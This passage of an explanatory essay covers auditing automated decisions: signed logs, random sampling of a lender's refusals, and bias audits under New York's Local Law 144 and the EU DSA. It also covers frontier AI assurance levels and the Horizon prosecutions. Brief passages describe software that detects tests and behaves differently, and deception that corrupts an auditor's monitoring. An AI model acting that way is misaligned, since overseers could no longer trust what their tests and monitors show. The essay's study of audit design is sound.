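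Refusals are easier to lose than approvals, because an approved loan produces a payment that appears on the bank's statements. For refusals, the lender can compare the number in the log with the number of letters its postal contractor charged for. The counts will still agree if an application disappears before it reaches any of the systems. In Certificate Transparency, a log operator gives each authority a signed promise to include its certificate by a deadline. The gateway could likewise give every applicant a signed receipt with a consecutive number. If no decision with that number appeared in the log within, say, a month, the applicant could prove the omission herself.

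### Who holds the keys and copies

Each system that writes to the record should sign its entries with its own key, stored in a device that can sign with the key but will not release it. Then someone who breaks into the ledger cannot forge entries from the gateway. The lending software, Joan Pryce and her staff should have no such key. An attacker who gained use of the gateway's key could add false entries from then on, but could not change entries covered by a root that the witnesses had already signed.

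The lender needs at least two full copies of the record, one of them held by an outside archive where the lender's own administrators cannot delete anything. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a neutral party could run a shared log when several organisations are involved, which would suit the lender and its supplier. The outside copy should be encrypted, because the archive has no reason to read payslips. The lender can split the decryption key among the head of compliance, the audit firm and the ombudsman so that any two of them can use it. The lender then cannot block an investigation by refusing to cooperate, and no one person can browse applicants' files. The keys that open the policy commitments need to be split in the same way, because if one were lost, the lender could not prove what its minimum income requirement had been.

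The roots need the widest distribution. Haber and Stornetta note in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that their scheme's security depends on certain hash values remaining reliably available. At one a day, the roots take up less than 12 kilobytes a year, and they contain no personal data. The lender can therefore send the roots to all three witnesses and print them in a newspaper, and anyone who has been refused a loan can keep a copy.

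## Auditing decisions without relying on the operator's account

The lender now has a record that nobody can secretly change, but it doesn't yet know how many of the refusals in that record were wrong. An auditor can find out by making some of the decisions again. She first chooses which claim to test and gets the data from a source the lender doesn't select. She then decides a random sample of the cases again, tests matched cases, traces each error to the decision that allowed it, and publishes the result.

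The claim "Our lending is accurate" is too vague to test. The lender could instead claim that in March fewer than 1 per cent of its refusals went to people whom policy 31 would have approved on their true figures. That wording specifies the month, the decisions covered and what counts as an error. The auditor and the lender should agree on it before the auditor opens any files. Otherwise, when the auditor finds a misread payslip, the lender may argue that it was a scanning error and not a lending error.

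### Drawing the sample

If 1 per cent of refusals are wrong, a refusal drawn at random has a 0.99 chance of being correct, and *n* of them have a 0.99ⁿ chance of all being correct. The auditor wants that chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.07

She therefore needs to check 299 refusals to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. At 12 minutes a file, that takes about 60 hours. The number hardly depends on the lender's size, so 299 files would also be enough for a bank with four million refusals.

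Rarer errors take a larger sample to detect. The scanner misreads about 20 payslips a month, and even if every misreading led to a refusal, they would make up only 0.5 per cent of the 4,000. A sample of 299 files would have about a 78 per cent chance of including at least one, and she would need 598 to raise that to 95 per cent. If she finds no errors in 299 files, she can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, but 39 people a month could still be wrongly refused.

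The sample also checks the estimate from the test with planted errors, which was that about 127 wrong refusals went out in a month. If that estimate is right, 299 refusal letters should include nine or ten wrong ones. If she finds 30, the planted errors were probably easier to spot than the real ones.

This arithmetic works only if every refusal has the same chance of selection. If the lender chose the 299 files itself, it could pick only correct ones even when the other 3,701 were all wrong, so a clean result would be consistent with any error rate from zero to 92.5 per cent. Asking the lender for more files would help little, because 2,000 clean ones would still leave 2,000 unchecked.

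The lender can bias the sample without meaning to deceive. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 refusals are wrong, and a clerk leaves out 200 files because their scans are hard to read. If 30 of the errors are in those 200 files, only ten remain among the other 3,800. The auditor's chance of finding at least one error falls from about 95 per cent to about 55 per cent.

The auditor should take the application numbers from the loan ledger, compare them with the gateway's receipts and draw the sample with her own random numbers. She should do this after the outside witnesses have signed the month's roots, so that nobody can alter the chosen files first. She should count any file the lender can't produce as an error. Otherwise, the lender would have a reason to lose embarrassing files.

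### Making the decisions again

The auditor could re-perform the van buyer's refusal in two ways. She could put the recorded income of 1,400 back into version 7.2 of the model, which would produce the same refusal. That would confirm that the model worked as recorded, but it would repeat the scanner's mistake. Or she could read the correct income of 2,400 from the payslip image and apply policy 31 herself, which is the only one of the two methods that would show the refusal was wrong.

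The auditor should decide each case herself before looking at the lender's decision, because auditors are presumably as prone to automation bias as radiologists. It also helps if a colleague reviews 50 of the same files without seeing her answers. If the two disagree about ten of them, their count of the lender's errors deserves little weight. She will also need to telephone some applicants or their employers, because an image of the records can't show a pay rise that came after it was made.

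### Matched cases

In a matched test, the auditor submits pairs of applications that differ in only one respect and compares the results. She could submit the same payslip in clear print and in faint print to find out whether faint printing leads to refusals. She could also test whether the lender penalises parents by inventing pairs of applicants who each spend 300 a month, one on a nursery and the other on a golf club. Their outgoings are equal, but only one appears to have children. Both applications must look ordinary, since Slack and colleagues showed that software can treat odd-looking test cases differently from real ones.

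If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, one pair with different results proves that the nursery made a difference in that case. Officers are less consistent, so testing them takes many pairs. Suppose the auditor submits 200 pairs and the results differ in 20. The lender refuses only the parent in 16 of these and only the golfer in four. If having children made no difference, a split at least that bad for parents would happen about six times in a thousand.

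Invented applicants have no credit history, so the auditor can recruit volunteers instead, or insert the paired applications after the credit check, which leaves that check untested. She also needs the lender's consent in advance, though its staff shouldn't know when the applications will arrive.

Matched pairs can miss indirect discrimination. For example, a system that rewards unbroken employment can disadvantage mothers, but it will give the same answer to a man and a woman with identical job histories. To find this kind of discrimination, the auditor has to compare results across groups of real applicants.

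### From errors to decisions

Suppose ten of the 299 refusals turn out to be wrong. That is 3.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 6 per cent, which contradicts the lender's claim of an error rate below 1 per cent. The auditor then uses the record to find which decision allowed each error. In six cases, the scanner misread a faint payslip and the officer never opened the image. In three, the scanner read the payslip correctly, but it was five months old and the applicant had since received a pay rise. In the last, the officer saw the right figure and still refused the application.

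Only one of the ten mistakes is clearly an officer's own, so a report that counted all ten as officers' mistakes would be misleading. The first six trace back to Pryce's decision to rely on a single scanned figure, and probably to her decision to give each officer 100 files a day. The next three trace back to whoever allowed payslips up to six months old. The officer who made the tenth should have a chance to explain it before the auditor reports it.

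The ombudsman should get the full report with the names. The public version can use job titles, but it should include the claim, the sampling method, the number of errors and missing files, and the lender's reply. It should also state the auditor's fee, who paid it, and anything she asked to see but could not.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators tested cars in a laboratory, on rollers, through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test and kept emissions low while it lasted, so even 299 cars chosen at random would all have passed. Regulators needed to change the test conditions to expose the cheating.

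The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had seen reports of European diesel cars that passed laboratory tests but polluted much more on the road. It commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars sold in the United States. Thompson, Carder and colleagues measured the exhaust of three cars with portable instruments on five Californian routes, which included motorways, city streets and mountain roads (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They called the cars A, B and C in their report, but Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, later identified them in a presentation.

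| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills | Not part of the laboratory tests |

Before setting out, the researchers checked each car's diagnostic system and found no fault codes, even though the Jetta emitted up to 35 times the limit. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. It averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on some flat stretches with the cruise control on, so testing only on those stretches would not have revealed the problem.

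These results did not prove that anyone had cheated. The BMW also exceeded the limit on hills, and Thompson and colleagues warned that three cars were too few for general conclusions. But the two Volkswagens had performed very differently on the road and in the laboratory, and California's regulator investigated why. The US Environmental Protection Agency's own testing programmes had not indicated a problem. In September 2015 the agency told manufacturers that it might require extra tests to look for such software. According to Thiruvengadam, the university had proposed a budget of about $194,000 for the project and received about $69,000.

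ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering 6,400 kilometres. Nearly all the suppliers of the European data belonged to a European Commission working group that was already preparing to add real-driving tests to the approval of new models. The EU made such tests compulsory for new models in 2017 and kept the laboratory test. It makes sense to have both. A laboratory can repeat the same test precisely, while road results vary with traffic and hills, but a road test is harder for software to detect.

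A lender can set up a test environment, a separate copy of its software, for auditors to use. An auditor can learn a lot there, including how the scanner handles a hundred faint payslips, but she should still compare the results with a random sample of real refusals. If the test environment misreads one payslip in a thousand and the real system misreads one in thirty, she should ask what differs between them.

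### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has required employers in the city to get a yearly bias audit of certain automated tools they use for hiring and promotion. The law defines a bias audit as an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines who counts as an independent auditor. The auditor must never have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, she may not work for the tool's vendor or an employer that uses it, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. But the employer or the vendor can choose and pay the auditor.

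The audit's main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In one of the department's examples, employers select 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7 per cent, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6 per cent. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7, or 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

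The impact ratio would be less useful for a lender that approves most applicants. If the lender refused 1,500 of 10,000 men and 2,500 of 10,000 women, its approval rates would be 85 and 75 per cent, giving an impact ratio of 0.88. The lender would satisfy the four-fifths rule while refusing women two-thirds more often than men.

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 bias audits they could find. Three-quarters of the reports containing them used data from real applicants, but 16 per cent used test data. Some auditors made up the test scores with a random number generator, so the scores provide no information about the tool. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.

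Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the impact ratios by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. In the department's example, 250 people were of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the employers had selected none of them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 / 640 and the impact ratio 0.51. If the employers had selected all 250, the ratio would be 1.27. In the published audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28 per cent when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones.

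The rules also let a vendor combine data from several employers, which can hide disparities at each one. Suppose one employer selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another does the reverse. Each has an impact ratio of 0.6, but together they select 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the combined ratio is 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the department's guidance for this reason and recommends measuring impact for each position. An employer that has used the tool must contribute its own data before relying on a combined audit, but readers of the audit often can't tell how much of the data came from that employer.

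Employers also have wide freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The study could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit might have no such tool or might have decided that its tool was exempt. Employers with bad results have a reason to keep them private, so the published audits, too, are a sample chosen by operators.

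The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Both methods, which an auditor would also use at the lender, showed enforcement to be far worse than the department's own figures indicated.

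Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, a seller of bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. They also report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The department argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but an office that waits for complaints and loses most of them would have little such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

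The law therefore still depends on the employer's word about whether it uses a covered tool, and usually on data from the employer or vendor about what the tool did. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to work out how to access the software and what evidence to collect. The city also relies on its own agencies to declare which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

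### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves companies less room to decide whether they need an audit. The European Commission designates the very large online platforms and search engines subject to the strictest rules, and each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Under Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, the auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months and must promise not to do so for the next 12. The same firm may not audit a company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. A company that gets anything less than a fully positive opinion has a month to explain how it will act on the recommendations or why it rejects them.

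The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives auditors much more to work with than New York does. The company must give them access to its data, staff, premises and computer systems. Auditors can test the live service as well as a simulated one, and can independently reproduce the company's accuracy figures. They may use samples, but must justify the size and method in their report. The regulation's definition of a misstatement includes errors in the test environment, so the Commission evidently considered that a company might doctor that environment to mislead auditors.

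However, the company still chooses the auditor and supplies the benchmarks on which she bases her criteria. Under the rules, if the company meets its own benchmark but the auditor doubts the benchmark, she should conclude "positive with comments". A lender under similar rules could count a review as complete once an officer closes the file. It would score 100 per cent, and the auditor's objection that nobody had read the payslips would appear as a comment on a positive result. The auditor should therefore be free to set the benchmark herself.

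### Grading audits by what they take on trust

An audit lasting a few weeks can't justify as much confidence as one lasting several years, but a published summary may not make the difference clear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how far an audit relies on what the company says. The paper covers frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

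| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor relies on | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements, plus her own tests of one system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Mainly evidence she gathers herself, including repeats of some of the company's tests | Problems outside her sample; sophisticated fraud |
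| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access and continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, surprise inspections and several separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was achievable, level 2 would be by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. One of the few existing examples of level 1 was the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

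They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and a lender's audit should cost far less. Stating what an audit takes on trust is useful whatever the audit costs. An auditor who draws her own sample and goes back to the payslips roughly meets the requirements of level 2. Someone who calculates impact ratios from a vendor's spreadsheet relies on the company even more than a level 1 auditor, who at least runs her own tests.

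Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit of one part can give a wrong picture of the company. At the lender, an auditor could thoroughly test the scoring model and find no fault while the scanner kept giving it wrong incomes. A correct conclusion can also go out of date within days if the company changes its software. They therefore want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, nobody should rely on an audit of model 7.2 to judge model 7.3.

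### Who pays, and who may look

Both New York and the EU let companies choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that this has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Even if fees that depend on the result are banned, an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's income, but there are so few frontier AI companies that auditors may find it hard to stay below that. Many of the experts also own shares in these companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

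The lender could solve most of this by letting the ombudsman choose the auditor. The lender would pay a fixed fee to the ombudsman's office, which would appoint a firm for three years and pass the money on. The firm could not sell the lender anything else, and the lender could not dismiss it for finding errors.

Companies have stronger arguments about secrecy and security. A thief who copies an AI model can run it without its safeguards, and at least two frontier AI companies have already had research stolen. Auditors who work for several competitors might pass on trade secrets, even by accident. Privacy and export laws restrict who may see some of the material. The lender can also fairly say that its applicants never agreed to let an outsider read their payslips.

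These are good reasons to control how auditors see the material. Brundage and colleagues suggest having them work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, dividing the most sensitive material among different people, and publishing only a summary while the board and sometimes regulators get the full report. Companies already share secrets with potential buyers under similar conditions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried protected hardware that lets an auditor test a model without either side revealing its secrets, though so far only on small systems.

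None of these concerns justifies letting a company choose which decisions the auditor examines. The lender can require her to read the payslips on its own computers and forbid her to copy them, but she must still pick the 299 files. Brundage and colleagues also want to stop the company from watching the tests, so that it can't prepare for the next ones. If the company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For example, if the scanner's supplier won't let anyone test its software, the auditor should report that the lender has failed to show that the scanner is reliable.

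## Proving responsibility when the record is disputed

An auditor can report that ten refusals in a sample of 299 were wrong without settling every detail of each one. A court or an ombudsman usually decides a single case, and the two sides may disagree about whether the computer's record of it is correct. The result can then depend on who has to prove that the computer was working. English criminal courts presume that it was, unless someone produces evidence that it may not have been. This presumption contributed to one of Britain's worst miscarriages of justice, in which courts convicted over 900 people in cases that relied on the Post Office's Horizon accounting system.

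### Section 69 and its repeal

Until 2000, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer-produced document was inadmissible in English courts as evidence of the facts in it unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault could not have affected the document. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The Ministry of Justice sets out the wording of section 69 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

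Courts required little evidence to satisfy section 69. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a woman accused of shoplifting said she had paid for the goods, but the shop's till rolls contained no record of the sale. A store detective who knew how the tills worked told the court that they had been running normally. The House of Lords accepted this evidence and held that prosecutors would rarely need to call an expert.

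The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, consulted on section 69 in 1995. The Post Office, which had long brought its own prosecutions, complained in its reply that the section made them harder. It wanted courts to presume that a machine was in working order and leave the defence to raise any doubt. The Post Office stood to gain from the change, though it can't have been trying to protect Horizon, which was not yet in use.

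In 1997 the Commission recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It argued that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by incorrect data entry, which section 69 did little to prevent. It also thought that complex systems were becoming too hard to certify, especially for someone who had only received a printout from another organisation's computer. Courts already presumed that mechanical devices such as traffic lights were working properly, and the Commission expected them to treat computers the same way. If a defendant produced evidence of a fault, the prosecution would have to prove that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

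The Commission was right about the person with somebody else's printout, but its claim about obvious errors was much weaker. Broken traffic lights usually look broken, whereas a £20,000 shortfall looks the same on a screen whether the money is missing or the software has miscounted. The lender's scanner likewise produced an income figure of 1,400 that looked ordinary.

### The Horizon prosecutions

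The Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. They counted their cash and stock, and Horizon calculated how much they should have. If they had less, the Post Office told them their contracts obliged them to pay the difference. Subpostmasters who could not pay or explain the shortfall often signed accounts that they knew did not match their cash, because the branch could not otherwise start the next trading period. They had then committed what looked like false accounting, even if no money had been missing. Many pleaded guilty to that charge so that prosecutors would drop a charge of theft.

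The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. It also had the contract with the company that held the data. That contract limited how many requests for detailed audit data the Post Office could make each year without paying extra, and the Post Office prosecuted many people without obtaining any of this data.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, admitted false accounting but denied stealing £74,000. Before her trial in 2010, her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon's faults, and asked the court to halt the case because they had not received it. The court refused. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution, and the jury convicted her. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Weeks earlier, staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office had discussed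 a bug that had put the accounts of about 60 branches out of balance without alerting staff there, but nobody told her lawyers. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than the one she had used, but evidence of it would have shown the jury that the software could create discrepancies that subpostmasters could not see.

In law, Misra could have rebutted the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all such evidence, and she could not ask by name for a document she didn't know existed.

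That evidence came out only through a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*, in which 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, sued as a group with money from a litigation funder. The Post Office at first resisted handing over Fujitsu's Known Error Log, which contained thousands of entries. Experts for both sides agreed there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the version introduced in 2010, though better, still had a significant number of bugs.

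He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete a branch's transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the original Horizon system, they could make an inserted transaction look as if it came from the branch. Horizon's record was therefore poor evidence of who had done what, as well as of how much money there should have been.

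The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one judgment in 2021. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with Horizon and had in effect made defendants prove that no loss had occurred. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024. In July 2025 the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report, which covered compensation and the harm to victims, including evidence that 13 people may have killed themselves. The inquiry deferred the question of who knew what. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), last updated in October, reports the government's progress on the recommendations. At the end of November 2026 the police said they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

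### What a shortfall proves

Some invented numbers show what was wrong with the reasoning in these cases. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce one set of accounts a month, or 120,000 a year, and the software gets 99.9 per cent of them right. The other 120 contain false shortfalls. Suppose also that 120 subpostmasters steal from their branches that year, and each theft produces one shortfall that looks just like the false ones. If Horizon reports a shortfall and nobody knows anything else, then:

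chance of theft = 120 / (120 + 120) = 1/2

A prosecutor could truthfully tell the jury that the software is right 999 times in a thousand, even though half the people it implicated would be innocent. False shortfalls, like the scanner's errors, are far more common among disputed cases than across all the system's work. The chance of theft would be lower still because some shortfalls would come from honest mistakes in counting cash.

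The presumption of reliability in effect replaces the second 120 in the formula with zero, which makes theft look certain. Nobody can know how wrong that is without knowing how many faults there are:

| False shortfalls a year | Thefts a year | Chance that a reported shortfall is a theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100% |
| 12 | 120 | 91% |
| 120 | 120 | 50% |
| 1,080 | 120 | 10% |

Evidence from outside the system can separate the guilty from the innocent. Suppose that 120 subpostmasters are thieves and 120 are innocent, and that a search of bank records would find unexplained money for 60 per cent of the thieves and 5 per cent of the innocent. That would be 72 thieves and six innocent people, so someone with unexplained money would have a 92 per cent chance of being a thief. If the search found nothing, the chance would fall to 30 per cent. A guilty plea to false accounting would help much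 less, because both an innocent subpostmaster and a thief had reason to enter one. If the Post Office counted convictions as proof that Horizon worked, each wrongful conviction would make the next defendant harder to believe.

### Three ways to change the rule

Parliament could restore section 69, as Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in February 2026 in Amendment 61 to the Victims and Courts Bill (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The amendment would again have required prosecutors to offer a reasonable demonstration that the hardware and software were reliable. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported admissibility requirements in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), arguing that they matter more as AI and deepfakes reach the courts.

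One difficulty with restoring section 69 is its breadth, since the Ministry of Justice thinks courts could now apply the old wording to text messages, emails and social media posts. A more serious difficulty is that section 69 might not have protected Misra. Long after its repeal, Fujitsu employees still included a standard paragraph in their witness statements declaring, in almost the words of section 69, that the system had been operating properly. If a supplier will routinely sign such a paragraph, it is self-attestation, and requiring it by law adds little.

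A second approach, proposed in 2021 by the barrister Paul Marshall and several experts in law and computing, would require anyone relying on computer evidence to hand over records of known errors, system changes and audits before a court presumes that the computer was working properly. The defendant would have to raise a doubt only after seeing these records. This would have given Misra's lawyers the Known Error Log. It should also add little expense, because a competent supplier keeps such records anyway. However, a supplier that never records its faults would have a clean log, so the rule must also deny the presumption to any party without a proper error log.

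A third possibility is to vary the scrutiny with the kind of evidence. The Ministry of Justice suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection. The reform would exclude evidence that a device only records, such as photographs, messages between people and the contents of a mobile phone. At the lender, the scanner's reading of 1,400 would face scrutiny but the image of the payslip would not, which seems right. But the ministry also exempted breathalyser readings. A breathalyser calculates its reading from a breath sample, so the better reason for exempting it is that officials test and approve each model before the police can use it.

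In March 2026 Chakrabarti replaced her first proposal with Amendment 21, which would have abolished the presumption. According to Parallel Parliament, computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Most text messages would have been admitted without an expert. But a defendant needs to know something about a system before she can reasonably challenge it. During the debate, as transcribed by Westminster Brief, one peer asked how the victim of a glitch could make her case without proper access to the system behind it. The amendment left that question to rules of court, so it would have worked only alongside a duty to disclose faults.

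The main argument against reform is that routine prosecutions would stall. The Ministry of Justice points out that computer evidence is common in high-volume cases such as driving offences. If 500,000 such cases a year each took an hour of an engineer's time, and an engineer worked 1,500 hours a year, the courts would need 333 engineers, most of whom would be checking evidence nobody disputed. If an engineer were needed only when a defendant raised a reasonable challenge, and that happened in 2 per cent of cases, seven would be enough. The argument therefore applies to requiring a certificate in every case, but not to Amendment 21.

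Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who campaigned for the subpostmasters, also replied that criminal courts in France, Germany and India had not ground to a halt despite their requirements for digital evidence. The minister had written to him that France requires proof that such evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. These countries' procedures differ from England's in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much a stricter rule would burden English courts, but it does make a general collapse seem less likely.

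### Reform through procedure rules

The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. Almost a year later it had led to no change, and Lord Keen, for the Conservatives, told the House of Lords that the government had had enough time (Parallel Parliament). The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, called Amendment 21 "extremely important" but preferred to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules and guidance to prosecutors. Chakrabarti accepted this and withdrew the amendment, but warned that everything would depend on the details.

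The details that have emerged are modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts in England and Wales, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working correctly, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). It approved some draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee's agenda describes the amendments as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admissibility.

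Those conditions are in sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 covers business documents. Under section 129, if a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the prosecution must prove that the information was accurate. That would help a subpostmaster whose assistant had typed £9,000 instead of £900, but not one who had typed every figure correctly before a bug altered the total. The section also expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. The van buyer's payslip was accurate, so if the same test applied to her case, the lender could pass it by producing the payslip and still rely on the scanner's figure of 1,400.

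Even these amendments have been slow to arrive. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), came mostly into force on 5 October. The rules cover matters from arrest warrants to the suspension of internet addresses, but do not amend Part 20, on hearsay, where the computer amendments belonged. A procedure rule may also have limited effect. At its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption of reliability comes from the common law too, so although a rule could make prosecutors disclose known faults earlier, abolishing the presumption probably requires an Act or a decision by a senior court.

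Delay makes old systems harder to challenge. Before Horizon, some branches used a Post Office program called Capture. When campaigners first raised doubts about it, the Post Office said that it had no information on the system, so they pieced together how it worked from what former users had kept. The Post Office nevertheless opposed the first appeal, brought on behalf of a woman who has since died. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe. By mid-November a third conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal. If nobody can now establish how a program behaved in the 1990s, presuming that it worked properly puts the whole burden of the lost records on the accused.

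### The proposed US Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert witness's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid this test by offering a program's output through a witness who can testify only to having run the program. The committee that drafts the evidence rules therefore published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, which would apply the same test to the output itself.

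Furman (2026) writes in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that some commentators saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. They also disagreed about whether an expert should always have to explain the system, or whether unbiased validation tests could be enough.

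In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend draft Rule 707 for the time being and revised it. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. It would also require reasonable notice to the other side. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

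One great advantage of the revised version over the English position is that the party relying on the system would have to prove that it is reliable. But the revised version might not have covered Horizon, because it defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and Horizon mainly added up transactions. The rule also applies only to evidence that would need an expert if a person gave it. Nobody needs expertise to read a payslip, so the rule probably wouldn't cover the lender's scanner, although it might cover the lender's credit model. Both limits leave out simple software that produces plausible but wrong figures, like those used to convict the subpostmasters.

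### Disclosure and explanation in the EU

The EU has gone furthest in discouraging companies from withholding evidence. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected.

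The court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the required evidence, or if the product broke mandatory safety requirements or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm, the court must presume whichever point the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

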